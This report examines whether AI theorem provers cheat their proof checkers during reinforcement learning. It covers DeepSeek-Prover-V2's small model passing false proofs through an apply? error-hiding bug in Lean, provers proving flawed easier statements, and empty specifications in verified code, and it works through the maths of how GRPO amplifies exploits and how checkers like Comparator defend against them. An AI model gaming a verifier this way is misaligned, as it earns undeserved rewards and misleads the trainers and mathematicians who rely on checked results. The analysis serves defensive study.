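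According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard closely checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for cheating, at a time when Lean's soundness bugs were recent news. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that it proved the statement in Mathlib. Buzzard accepted that Claude had proved the theorem. The proof was 13.4 million lines long and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores.

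## Have AI provers cheated their checkers?

Buzzard had one proof to examine for cheating, but an AI model in training can submit thousands each round, and usually only a program checks them.

### How acceptance becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. For theorem proving, a program called a harness computes the reward by running the checker on the model's text and turning the outcome into a number.

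Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical arrangement, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a prover for Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. The trainer picks 256 theorems that are hard for the model but within its reach.
2. The model writes 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, or 8,192 in all.
3. The harness runs Lean on every candidate and pays 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if not.
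4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same theorem. If four of the 32 proofs pass, the average is 1/8, so training makes proofs like those four more likely and proofs like the other 28 less likely.

If all 32 proofs pass or all fail, comparing them provides no training signal, so the choice of theorems matters. Apart from an early penalty for departing from the planned outline, the reward does not depend on how a proof passed Lean's check.

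DeepSeek also used Lean's verdicts for expert iteration. In this method, the current model attempts problems that earlier versions could not solve, and the proofs Lean accepts are added to the next version's training data. If Lean wrongly accepts a proof, the next version is trained to imitate it.

Many provers of 2025 and 2026, including Kimina-Prover, were trained with machine-checked rewards. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a model use Lean's feedback to revise its proof over several turns. One of their two starting models was the smaller version of DeepSeek's prover, so flaws in one system's behavior could carry over to another. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is a later example of training with machine-checked rewards.

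Developers train models to write verified software in the same way. They often use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Both check code against a specification mostly automatically, with hints from the programmer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists several such projects, including Re:Form, which trains on Dafny. It warns that all of these projects reward the checker's verdict, which a model "can learn to obtain by other means".

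### Where an undeserved reward can arise

A model can earn an undeserved reward through a fault in any of five layers.

| Layer | What can go wrong | AI systems known to have profited |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | the formal statement is easier than the intended one | Aristotle, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, generators of Verus tasks |
| Harness | the harness overlooks an axiom or a missing theorem | Graph2Tac, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
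| Front end | an error message disappears | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
| Compiler | compiled code gives a wrong answer | none known |
| Kernel | the kernel accepts an invalid proof | none known, unless a person asked for it |

Graph2Tac, a prover for Coq (now called Rocq), is the only Rocq case in the table. Jason Rute, who worked on it, recalled that it had found an axiom asserting False, which the developers had not taken care to rule out. Listing the axioms each proof depends on would have revealed this.

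Some weaknesses arise only if the harness accepts a whole file instead of just a proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute showed that a file can change the meaning of the plus sign and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's usual checks pass, because the kernel has correctly checked a true statement about a different operation. Rute presented this as a trick models could learn in training, not one they had used.

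### DeepSeek's missing theorems

DeepSeek released its prover in April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American university competition. The small model solved 13 that the large one had not. Ren and colleagues reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", noting that the small model often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the large model did not.

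In hindsight, the small model's scores were suspicious. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs straight away, but only 11 when it reasoned first. On every other benchmark in the paper, it scored higher when it reasoned first.

Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, started a discussion of the results on Lean's Zulip forum. The next day, 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the small model's sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial without it. This tactic, meant for people still working on a proof, searches Lean's library and prints suggestions. If none of them proves the goal, it leaves a gap, as `sorry` does. Pietro Monticone confirmed that both proofs were incomplete and found a third false proof among the solutions DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition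 problems.

Lean should have complained about these proofs. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced its silence to two faults that worked together in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used:

- The functions for cardinal numbers brought in a universe level that did not appear in the theorem's statement. Lean noticed this error but did not display it. Lean hides an error message that involves certain gaps, on the assumption that it has already reported the gap itself. `apply?` had left such a gap without reporting it.
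- The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean would have given its usual warning about unfinished proofs only at the next stage, which it never reached.

Lean therefore finished without an error or a warning, but it never added the theorem to its environment, and the kernel never checked the proof. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that its harness relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did the same. Such a harness would accept the proof because Lean reported no problems.

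Kim Morrison called the fault a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. That fairly describes the kernel's part in the fault. But the harness rewarded files that compiled cleanly, even if nobody could use the theorem afterwards.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which routine checks would have exposed the false proofs. Recompiling the files would not have, and neither would running lean4checker alone, because there was no stored theorem for it to recheck. Printing each theorem's axioms would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. The particular combination of faults was gone in Lean 4.13.0, but Zhu found a variant that remained, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

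### How many results changed?

The defect did little damage to the main results.

| Result | First claim | After checking | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test problems | 217 of 244 | 217 | none |
| miniF2F, validation problems | 222 of 244 | one fewer | front-end defect |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | two faulty statements |
| PutnamBench, extra problems solved by the small model | 13 | several invalid | front-end defect |

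GasStationManager, SafeVerify's maintainer, ran the tool on the 439 released miniF2F proofs, and only the one Monticone had found was false. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the same tool on the large model's 49 proofs, and all passed. Tsoukalas then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found two that were much easier than they should have been. The model failed to prove the corrected versions.

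DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek admits in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The exact number is unclear.

The best available measurement is one false proof in 439, but it covers only the solutions DeepSeek chose to publish, at most one per problem, so it is not the rate of cheating in training. The small model's PutnamBench results were much worse, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many candidates in each training round used the trick.

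It is also unclear which model wrote the false miniF2F proof, but it was probably a separate 7-billion-parameter prover rather than the large model. Ren and colleagues collected 220 of the 222 validation solutions during an earlier phase of training, in which the smaller prover filled in the details. The large model added only two, both in a different category from the false proof. GasStationManager thought the large model wrote it, because the revised paper lowered that model's score by one. If the smaller prover wrote it, DeepSeek's procedure would have added it to the examples for later models, which might have learned the trick from it.

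### Did the model learn to exploit the fault?

Zhu at first thought it was a coincidence that the proofs contained both `apply?` and functions for cardinal numbers. After finding that the functions, which had appeared "completely out of the blue", helped to hide the error, Zhu concluded that the small model had probably discovered the fault and exploited it. Xin had never seen `apply?` in the previous prover's output.

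The trick also hid other mistakes. Monticone found that one sample proof contained a block of invalid steps and the other had a failed step just before `apply?`. Auguste Poiroux suggested the model might have learned to use the tactic to get past errors when it was stuck.

The model could have produced the combination by chance, without understanding Lean's error handling, and training could then have made it more common. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model learned the exploit and the large one did not, which would explain why the small model did better on some problems.

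*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". DeepSeek's results do not support so broad a claim. Both models were apparently trained against the same harness, but the large one rarely or never used the `apply?` trick. Rute was surprised that even the small model did not use it more, since it could have "solved" every problem. Another participant, Leni Aniva, guessed that DeepSeek had stopped training before the model came to rely on the trick.

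Other developers soon closed this gap. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default, and *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes an interface to Lean that supports the tactic but inspects its results to prevent false positives.

### Proving an easier statement

More cases have come from faulty statements than from faulty software. The best-known case involves Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of the problem that was weaker than what Erdős meant. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

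DeepSeek's prover did something similar on CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. In the discussion started by Jiang, Rute reported that the revised paper gives an example in which the model exploited contradictory assumptions. The problem comes from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault that is very probably in the same problem. The problem was meant to assume that N is the shortest period of an infinite word, the smallest number of letters after which it repeats. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period, apparently without excluding 0. Every word "repeats" after 0 letters, so the assumption was impossible to satisfy and the theorem was trivial to prove.

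Whether this is cheating is debatable. The model had to prove a formal statement, and it did. A careful mathematician given the same formal task might have used the contradiction too, though ideally with a note pointing it out. But the reward is undeserved if the trainer wanted a model that can do combinatorics.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many such faults when they ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The tests produced 398 findings with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Many of the versions overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. Half of the findings were in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, where the tests flagged 199 uses of axioms. An axiom in a problem file can let a prover cite the claim it is supposed to prove.

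A faulty statement can also prevent a prover from earning a reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were impossible as stated and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek's small model solved three of the corrected versions and a Kimina model solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. Errors in both directions can partly cancel, so a benchmark score or an average training reward can look plausible despite them.

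The model may also choose the statement it proves. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Derek M. Jones's warning that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. This evidence is second-hand, but work on verified code shows the same weakness more directly.

### Empty specifications in verified code

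A function's specification consists mainly of a precondition, which states what must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which states what the function guarantees afterwards. If the model writes both, it can make verification trivial. Every program meets a postcondition that is always true, even a program that does nothing useful. Every program also passes if the precondition is always false, because the guarantee then covers only situations that never occur.

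*ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a collection translated from Dafny to Verus showed signs of this kind of reward hacking. Its researchers asked a language model five times, with slightly different instructions, whether each program's specification made it trivial. They used the majority answer and kept 67 tasks. "Many" is their impression from inspecting the tasks, and they did not measure how often it happened.

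This can happen without reinforcement learning. If a developer generates thousands of programs and keeps the ones that verify, programs with empty specifications will be overrepresented, because they always verify. A model trained on that collection can learn to write empty specifications.

*SpecRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write specifications, explains that a model may learn to write empty ones because an empty specification that verifies can earn a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that fails. The model may then need many updates to recover. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for empty specifications. It also gives none if the model changes the original program or adds an `assume` statement, which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof. SpecRL presents these rules as safeguards and does not say how often models broke them.

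### Can de Moura and Breitner both be right?

Lean's developers have given different accounts of whether AI systems try to exploit bugs in its implementation. In March 2026 de Moura wrote that systems trained on Lean sometimes do. In December Breitner wrote that he had seen no agent do this without being asked, and he called the worry "theoretical".

The two statements differ in scope. De Moura was writing about systems trained on Lean and about Lean's whole implementation, including the front end, so the DeepSeek case fits his description. Breitner was writing about agents, in a passage on bugs in the kernel and other checkers. An agent usually works through a task in many steps and uses tools, whereas DeepSeek's small model wrote a complete proof in one go, and its false proofs never reached the kernel.

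De Moura and Breitner may also have had different evidence. Most attempts to cheat during training would be visible only to the company training the model. De Moura could have heard about such attempts from developers, while Breitner could truthfully say he had not seen any.

Breitner's sentence is too broad if read literally, because it refers to "bugs in Lean" and DeepSeek's model exploited one. Nobody is known to have asked the model to do so. The sentence could be defended on the grounds that the model was not an agent, or that it repeated a rewarded pattern without "trying" to do anything. This distinction matters little to a trainer, because training rewards the false proof either way.

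De Moura and Breitner can therefore both be right if de Moura's remark is about training and the front end, and Breitner's is about agents in use and the kernel. They would conflict if an agent had attacked the kernel without being asked, but no such case has been published. The confirmed cases of AI systems benefiting from a fault on their own all involve the statement, the harness or the front end. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did exploit a kernel bug, but a person wanted that result.

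AI provers could have exploited kernel bugs without anyone noticing, so the absence of known cases is limited evidence that it hasn't happened. A proof that exploits a kernel bug passes the harness like any other, and rechecking, which could expose it, can be hard with AI-written proofs. When RexWang, a participant in Jiang's discussion, reran DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly for harmless reasons such as renamed theorems. A proof that failed because it had relied on a bug would have been easy to overlook among them.

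## What false acceptance rate should a trainer assume?

Even without a known case of an AI model exploiting a kernel bug unprompted, a trainer who sends a checker millions of attempts needs some idea of how many false proofs could get through. That depends on the false acceptance rate, the probability that a checker accepts a submission that proves nothing, which in turn depends on who writes the submissions. Three rates are easy to confuse:

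| Rate | What it depends on | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found per year | the code, and how hard people search it | about 2.4 each for Rocq and Lean |
| False acceptances per honest proof | how often ordinary proofs run into a bug | no known case among published theorems |
| False acceptances per rewarded attempt | what the model tries, which training changes | unmeasured for kernels |

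The number of bugs found per year does not determine the other two rates. Rocq's bug with constructor number 256 counts as one bug. It caused no false acceptances for a mathematician who never defined a type with 257 constructors, but a model that had learned to exploit it could have done so in every attempt. The difficulty of triggering a bug matters more than the count. A checker with ten bugs that each need 18 GB of free memory may be safer for a trainer than a checker with one bug as easy to trigger as the one in the Isabelle build that accepted `sorry`.

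The values of p, q and e in the calculations below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a kernel.

### What honest proofs can show

If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of rechecking n independent honest proofs and finding no false acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p = 3/n (for example, 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 3/n is the upper bound on p with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three mentioned earlier. For a library of 200,000 theorems, the bound would be 15 in a million. The real bound is weaker because theorems in a library share authors, tactics and habits, so they are not independent.

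A bound on the false acceptance rate estimated from a clean library covers only proofs similar to those in the library. Developers have already fixed most of the bugs that honest users run into, so the remaining bugs are mostly in parts of the checker that those users rarely use. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit those bugs. A clean library is therefore weak evidence that the checker will rarely accept false proofs during training.

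### How many attempts would it take?

Let p now be the probability that a single attempt by the model exploits a bug. The probability that N independent attempts all miss is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being falsely accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 9.5% over 100 million attempts and 63% over a billion. Over ten billion attempts, at least one false acceptance is almost certain.

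A hundred million attempts is a large but plausible number. DeepSeek's prover wrote 8,192 candidate proofs per round, so it would have needed about 12,200 rounds to reach it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, trained on about 80 million formal problems, so even one attempt at each would come close. The lectures call the reliability of AlphaProof's output "equivalent to the mathematical axiomatic system itself", which is correct only if p is zero.

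A trainer can't establish from experience alone that the false acceptance rate, p, is low enough. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 1% over 10⁸ attempts, p must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. Demonstrating this by the rule of three would take 30 billion attempts with no false acceptances, and somebody would have to recheck every accepted proof.

The formula assumes that p is fixed and known, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a trainer is 90% sure that the model cannot exploit the checker at all, and thinks that otherwise p is 10⁻⁶. The average value of p is then 10⁻⁷, and putting this average into the formula with N = 10⁸ makes a hit look almost certain. But the correct probability is about 10%, the chance that the model can exploit the checker. If it can, 10⁸ attempts will almost surely produce a hit.

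Attempts are not independent either, since they come from the same model and often concern the same theorem. Suppose p is again 10⁻⁹, but attempts come in batches of 100 that all contain the exploit or all lack it. There are then only a million independent chances, and the probability of any hit falls from 9.5% to 0.1%. The expected number of hits stays the same because each successful batch contains 100. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any hit occurs, but the first successful batch has a larger effect on training because it produces 100 rewards instead of one.

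### What happens after the first hit?

Many trainers, including DeepSeek, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes similar attempts more or less likely. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

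Suppose k of the G attempts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0:

1. The average reward is k/G.
2. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G.
3. A success exceeds the average by (G − k)/G.
4. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives an advantage of √((G − k)/k).

A lone success (k = 1) therefore has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 7.9 for a group of 64 and about 5.6 for DeepSeek's groups of 32. If half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of only 1.

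This rule makes sense when a rare success reflects a good idea. But in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out that a lucky guess gets the same advantage as sound reasoning, because the formula contains only the number of successes. An exploit gets that advantage too. GRPO clips updates to limit how far they can change the model's probabilities, but Wang and colleagues found that this removes little of the amplification.

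Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this removes the extra weight that GRPO puts on very easy and very hard problems. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the change makes a lone success's advantage nearly three times smaller in groups of eight. In a group of 64, the advantage falls from 7.9 to 0.98, which is still about twice the 0.5 that a success in an evenly split group would get.

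One hit may not be enough for an exploit to take over, even when the advantage is large. Suppose the exploit is 50 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), and a single update makes each token 5% more likely. The whole exploit then becomes 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, times as likely. If p was 10⁻⁹ before, it is now about 10⁻⁸, so the exploit is still rare. But the chance of another hit in the next 10⁸ attempts has risen from 9.5% to about two in three, unless later training on other proofs undoes the change.

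Training favors an exploit that works on every problem over real proofs for two further reasons. First, the exploit is nearly the same text every time, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all of them. Proofs of different theorems need different steps, so learning to prove one helps only partly with the next. Second, on the hardest problems, the model's attempts contain no real proofs to reward. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but if one contains the exploit, that attempt is the only success to learn from.

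As the exploit spreads, the advantage of each success shrinks, until the model gets perfect scores and stops learning.

Expert iteration can pass on an exploit more directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an experiment with coding models in which 1.2% of the training examples contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on this data began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

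### When is an accepted proof probably false?

Suppose an attempt at a problem yields a real proof with probability q and a successful exploit with probability e. The checker accepts both, so the share of acceptances that are false is

e/(q + e)

The table shows this share for e = 10⁻⁶, one exploit in a million attempts.

| Chance of a real proof, q | False share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 in a million |
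| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% |
| 0, for example because the statement is false | 100% |

The checker and the exploit rate are the same in every row, but an accepted proof of a textbook exercise is almost certainly real, while an accepted proof of a problem the model could hardly ever solve may well be false. Open problems are often in the lower rows, especially since q has to account for the possibility that the statement is not provable. The acceptances that would be most valuable therefore most need rechecking. A stronger model raises q, but this improves the odds only if its ability to find exploits grows more slowly.

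More attempts make it more likely that some proof will pass, but they don't change the share of false proofs among those that pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this argument about programs that models keep rewriting until they pass a set of tests. It classed proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer. With e = 0, the false share is zero for any problem the model can solve, however rarely. But as the table shows, even a tiny e can make the false share large if the problem is hard enough.

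Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured what share of accepted proofs were invalid because of a fault outside the kernel. They ran DeepSeek's small prover on 659 PutnamBench problems, comparing direct proof attempts with a tree search, which splits the problem into steps and puts more effort into the promising ones. They then listed the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on an unproved gap.

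| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Left after the audit | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Direct attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

On miniF2F, where the same model solved at least 75% of the problems, the audit removed nothing. The formula predicts this difference between an easy and a hard benchmark. The results also fit Stroebl and colleagues' argument, since more searching raised the number of false solutions from 4 to 19, while their share stayed above 40% in three of the four runs. However, these are single runs with small counts, and Bodla and Yang do not attribute the false solutions to the search method.

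In these data, e also varies with the prover and the problems. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover, had no false solutions on any benchmark. On two sets of physics problems, DeepSeek's model almost never tried the trick and never succeeded with it. Bodla and Yang suggest the model did not know enough about formal physics to write the surrounding proof that the trick needs.

### Do rare errors spoil training?

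Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a reassuring answer for random errors. They modelled training with a verifier that sometimes gives the wrong verdict by chance. The outcome depends on the difference

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is positive, the model still learns to give correct answers, and the errors only slow it down. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The paper's experiments with a small model writing Python programs showed the same turning point. A kernel that accepts every real proof and one false proof in a million has J = 0.999999, so by this measure the errors would be too rare to notice.

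Unlike a random error, an exploit for a kernel bug works every time on the same version, so the model being trained can learn to use it. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several behaviours earn the reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually dominates. An exploit that the checker accepts is one of those behaviours, so on any one problem it would dominate if it started out more likely than any single way of writing a real proof. The danger is again greatest on problems with a tiny q.

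In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a deliberately broken verifier, which accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" in one experiment and any answer containing "python" in another. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier and 0.6% with the "python" verifier.

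The two words had such different effects because the model had a different habit with each. With "Certainly", it added a polite opening and mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then gave an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was before training and how compatible it was with correct answers. Habits that conflicted with correct answers ruined the model if they were common, but faded if they were rare, because correct answers earned rewards without them.

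The verifier's average error rate poorly predicted how well the model turned out. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. When it accepted these errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse because training pushed the model's answers in that direction.

A kernel exploit is rare at the start and conflicts with writing a real proof, so Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that it would normally fade. But this requires real proofs that earn rewards. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found that in programming tasks, cheating took over when honest solutions earned too little, and limiting the rewards for correct solutions made this happen sooner. A prover that trains mostly on problems beyond its ability is in a similar position because it rarely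 earns rewards for real proofs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary verifier errors can be harmless. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding one group with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about 100 stricter tests per task. The main comparisons were fixed in advance. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The share of rewarded solutions that failed the stricter tests did not grow over 400 training steps. About half of those solutions were actually wrong, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

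This result applies less well to a universal exploit. Each wrong program in Zhang's experiment earned a reward on one task, so learning it did not help with the others. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training was short.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. The experiments by Egashira, Zhang, and Wu and Tang concerned arithmetic and programming, so none tested a kernel bug.

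### Is the risk negligible?

The case for ignoring kernel exploits during training is fairly strong:

- The exploit may be impossible to submit. If a trainer succeeds in keeping metaprograms out, p may be zero for many of Lean's known kernel bugs.
- Easier tricks come first. A model is more likely to find a faulty statement or a careless harness than a kernel bug, so the kernel is rarely the weakest point.
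- On problems that the model can often solve, real proofs should crowd out a rare exploit. One false reward among millions would do little damage.
- Lean already works well as a source of rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that trained models on their own majority answers after checking them in Lean. One model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for training with the true answers.
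- A universal exploit should be easy to notice once it spreads, because the model would suddenly "prove" everything.

The last point is right if somebody looks. A trainer can mix in statements that are known to be false, without rewarding any accepted proofs of them. Since q is zero for these statements, every acceptance reveals a fault. If the exploit works on any statement and has spread to 1% of attempts, 500 attempts at false statements have about a 99% chance of exposing it. If it appears in only one in a million attempts, the same test would almost certainly miss it. The test would also miss a model that recognises the false statements and uses the exploit only on hard problems. Unexpected successes don't always raise suspicion either. DeepSeek's researchers first reported their small model's unexpected successes as a new skill.

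Repairs give a training run limited protection. The median lifetime of a Rocq bug was 2.7 years. If bugs disappear at a steady rate, one present at the start of a three-month run has only about a 6% chance of being fixed before the run ends. Trainers also have reasons not to upgrade. Bodla and Yang cite a prover whose miniF2F score fell from 90% to 80% when it moved to a newer version of Mathlib. Their own experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the repair of the known variant of the DeepSeek fault. Upgrading the checker stops the rewards for a habit the model has already learned, but it doesn't remove the habit.

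It seems reasonable to assume that kernel exploits have a negligible effect when a model submits only ordinary proof steps and trains mostly on problems it can solve. That assumption is much harder to justify for a strong model that submits whole files, has read public bug reports, and works on problems it almost never solves. No single false acceptance rate fits both cases, and a trainer can't estimate the rate for the second from past bug counts.

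A trainer in the second situation can at least measure the false share by rechecking a random sample of accepted proofs. By the rule of three, finding no false proofs among 3,000 would put the share below 1 in 1,000. The sample should come from the hardest problems, because easy ones would dilute it with proofs that are almost certainly real. It should also include proofs from late in training, since Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own output at the start and end of training. The recheck will miss any exploit that works on both checkers, so the true share could exceed the bound.

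## How much do second checkers, sandboxes and verified checkers help?

A second checker can expose a false proof only if it rejects the proof and the submission has not already tampered with the statement, the stored proof or the computer. Most of the evidence comes from Lean because it has the fullest set of precautions against both problems.

### From check marks to Comparator

The Lean Language Reference recommends four checks, each stricter than the one before.

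| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | the kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | a gap in an earlier theorem |
| List of axioms | reveals gaps and extra axioms anywhere behind the theorem | a theorem that a metaprogram stored without the kernel |
| lean4checker | replays the stored proofs through the kernel | a malformed compiled file, or an altered statement |
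| Comparator with an external checker | a sandbox, a trusted copy of the statement and a second kernel | a bug that all the checkers share, or a mistake in the trusted copy |

Only Comparator is meant for determined attackers. The user writes a file called the challenge, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. The submitter supplies the solution, a file with the same theorem and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, lists the steps:

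1. Compile the challenge in a sandbox that can write to little besides the project's build folder.
2. Write the compiled challenge out as text, in a stricter sandbox.
3. Do the same with the solution. Any malicious code in it runs at this stage.
4. Check that everything the theorem's statement depends on is identical in both exports, along with the basic definitions that have a special meaning to the kernel.
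5. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
6. Replay the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned this on, through nanoda.

Step 4 catches a redefined plus sign, because the new operation doesn't match the one in the challenge. Step 5 rejects proofs that rely on compiled code. SafeVerify makes similar comparisons but, unlike Comparator, it reads Lean's compiled files, and this let Hanson's malformed number through.

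A user who has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox can no longer trust the challenge, since the solution's code may have changed it. The sandbox can also fail, because Comparator's sandboxing program has a vulnerability that needs a workaround until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

In some challenges, the submitter must supply more than a proof. A user might leave a proposition blank and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it, hoping that the submitter will fill in True or False. The submitter can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so all such challenges need an additional check, possibly by a person, according to Reservoir's page.

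Writing a trustworthy challenge can also be hard. In November 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

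The manual for Lean 4.31 reserved Comparator for "high risk scenarios" such as proof marketplaces and unaligned AI. The latest version of The Lean Language Reference recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. A trainer who follows this advice would have to run Comparator on every candidate proof.

### One command, and 36 checkers

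Within a week of the discovery of DeepSeek's false proofs in May 2025, Jason Rute posted a wish list on Zulip. He wanted an official checker that was secure against tactics, macros and other user code, with a specification so that others could write their own versions.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. According to de Moura, the option `--paranoid` adds four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

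Anyone can enter a checker in the Lean Kernel Arena, which had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 by December. Its tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker must reject, 150 valid ones that it must accept, and 30 cases where either answer is allowed. Two good checkers can therefore disagree on those 30 without either having a soundness bug.

In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, although the site also counts a crash of nanoda as a rejection (*Checker "nanoda"*). lean4lean rejects all 97 too but fails on seven of the valid proofs, which is inconvenient rather than unsound (*Checker "lean4lean"*). Nine other checkers get between one and six of the 97 wrong (*Round in progress*). Many of the tests come from known bugs, so a perfect score is weak evidence about unknown ones.

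The number 36 also overstates the variety. For example, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, which would have started with all of nanoda's bugs.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers falsely accept a submission with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their faults are independent, both accept it with probability p₁ × p₂. In general, the probability is

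p₁ × (probability that checker 2 accepts, given that checker 1 has)

If two checkers accept an invalid proof with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept it is at most the smaller of the two. It equals the smaller one if every invalid proof that the better checker accepts is also accepted by the other.

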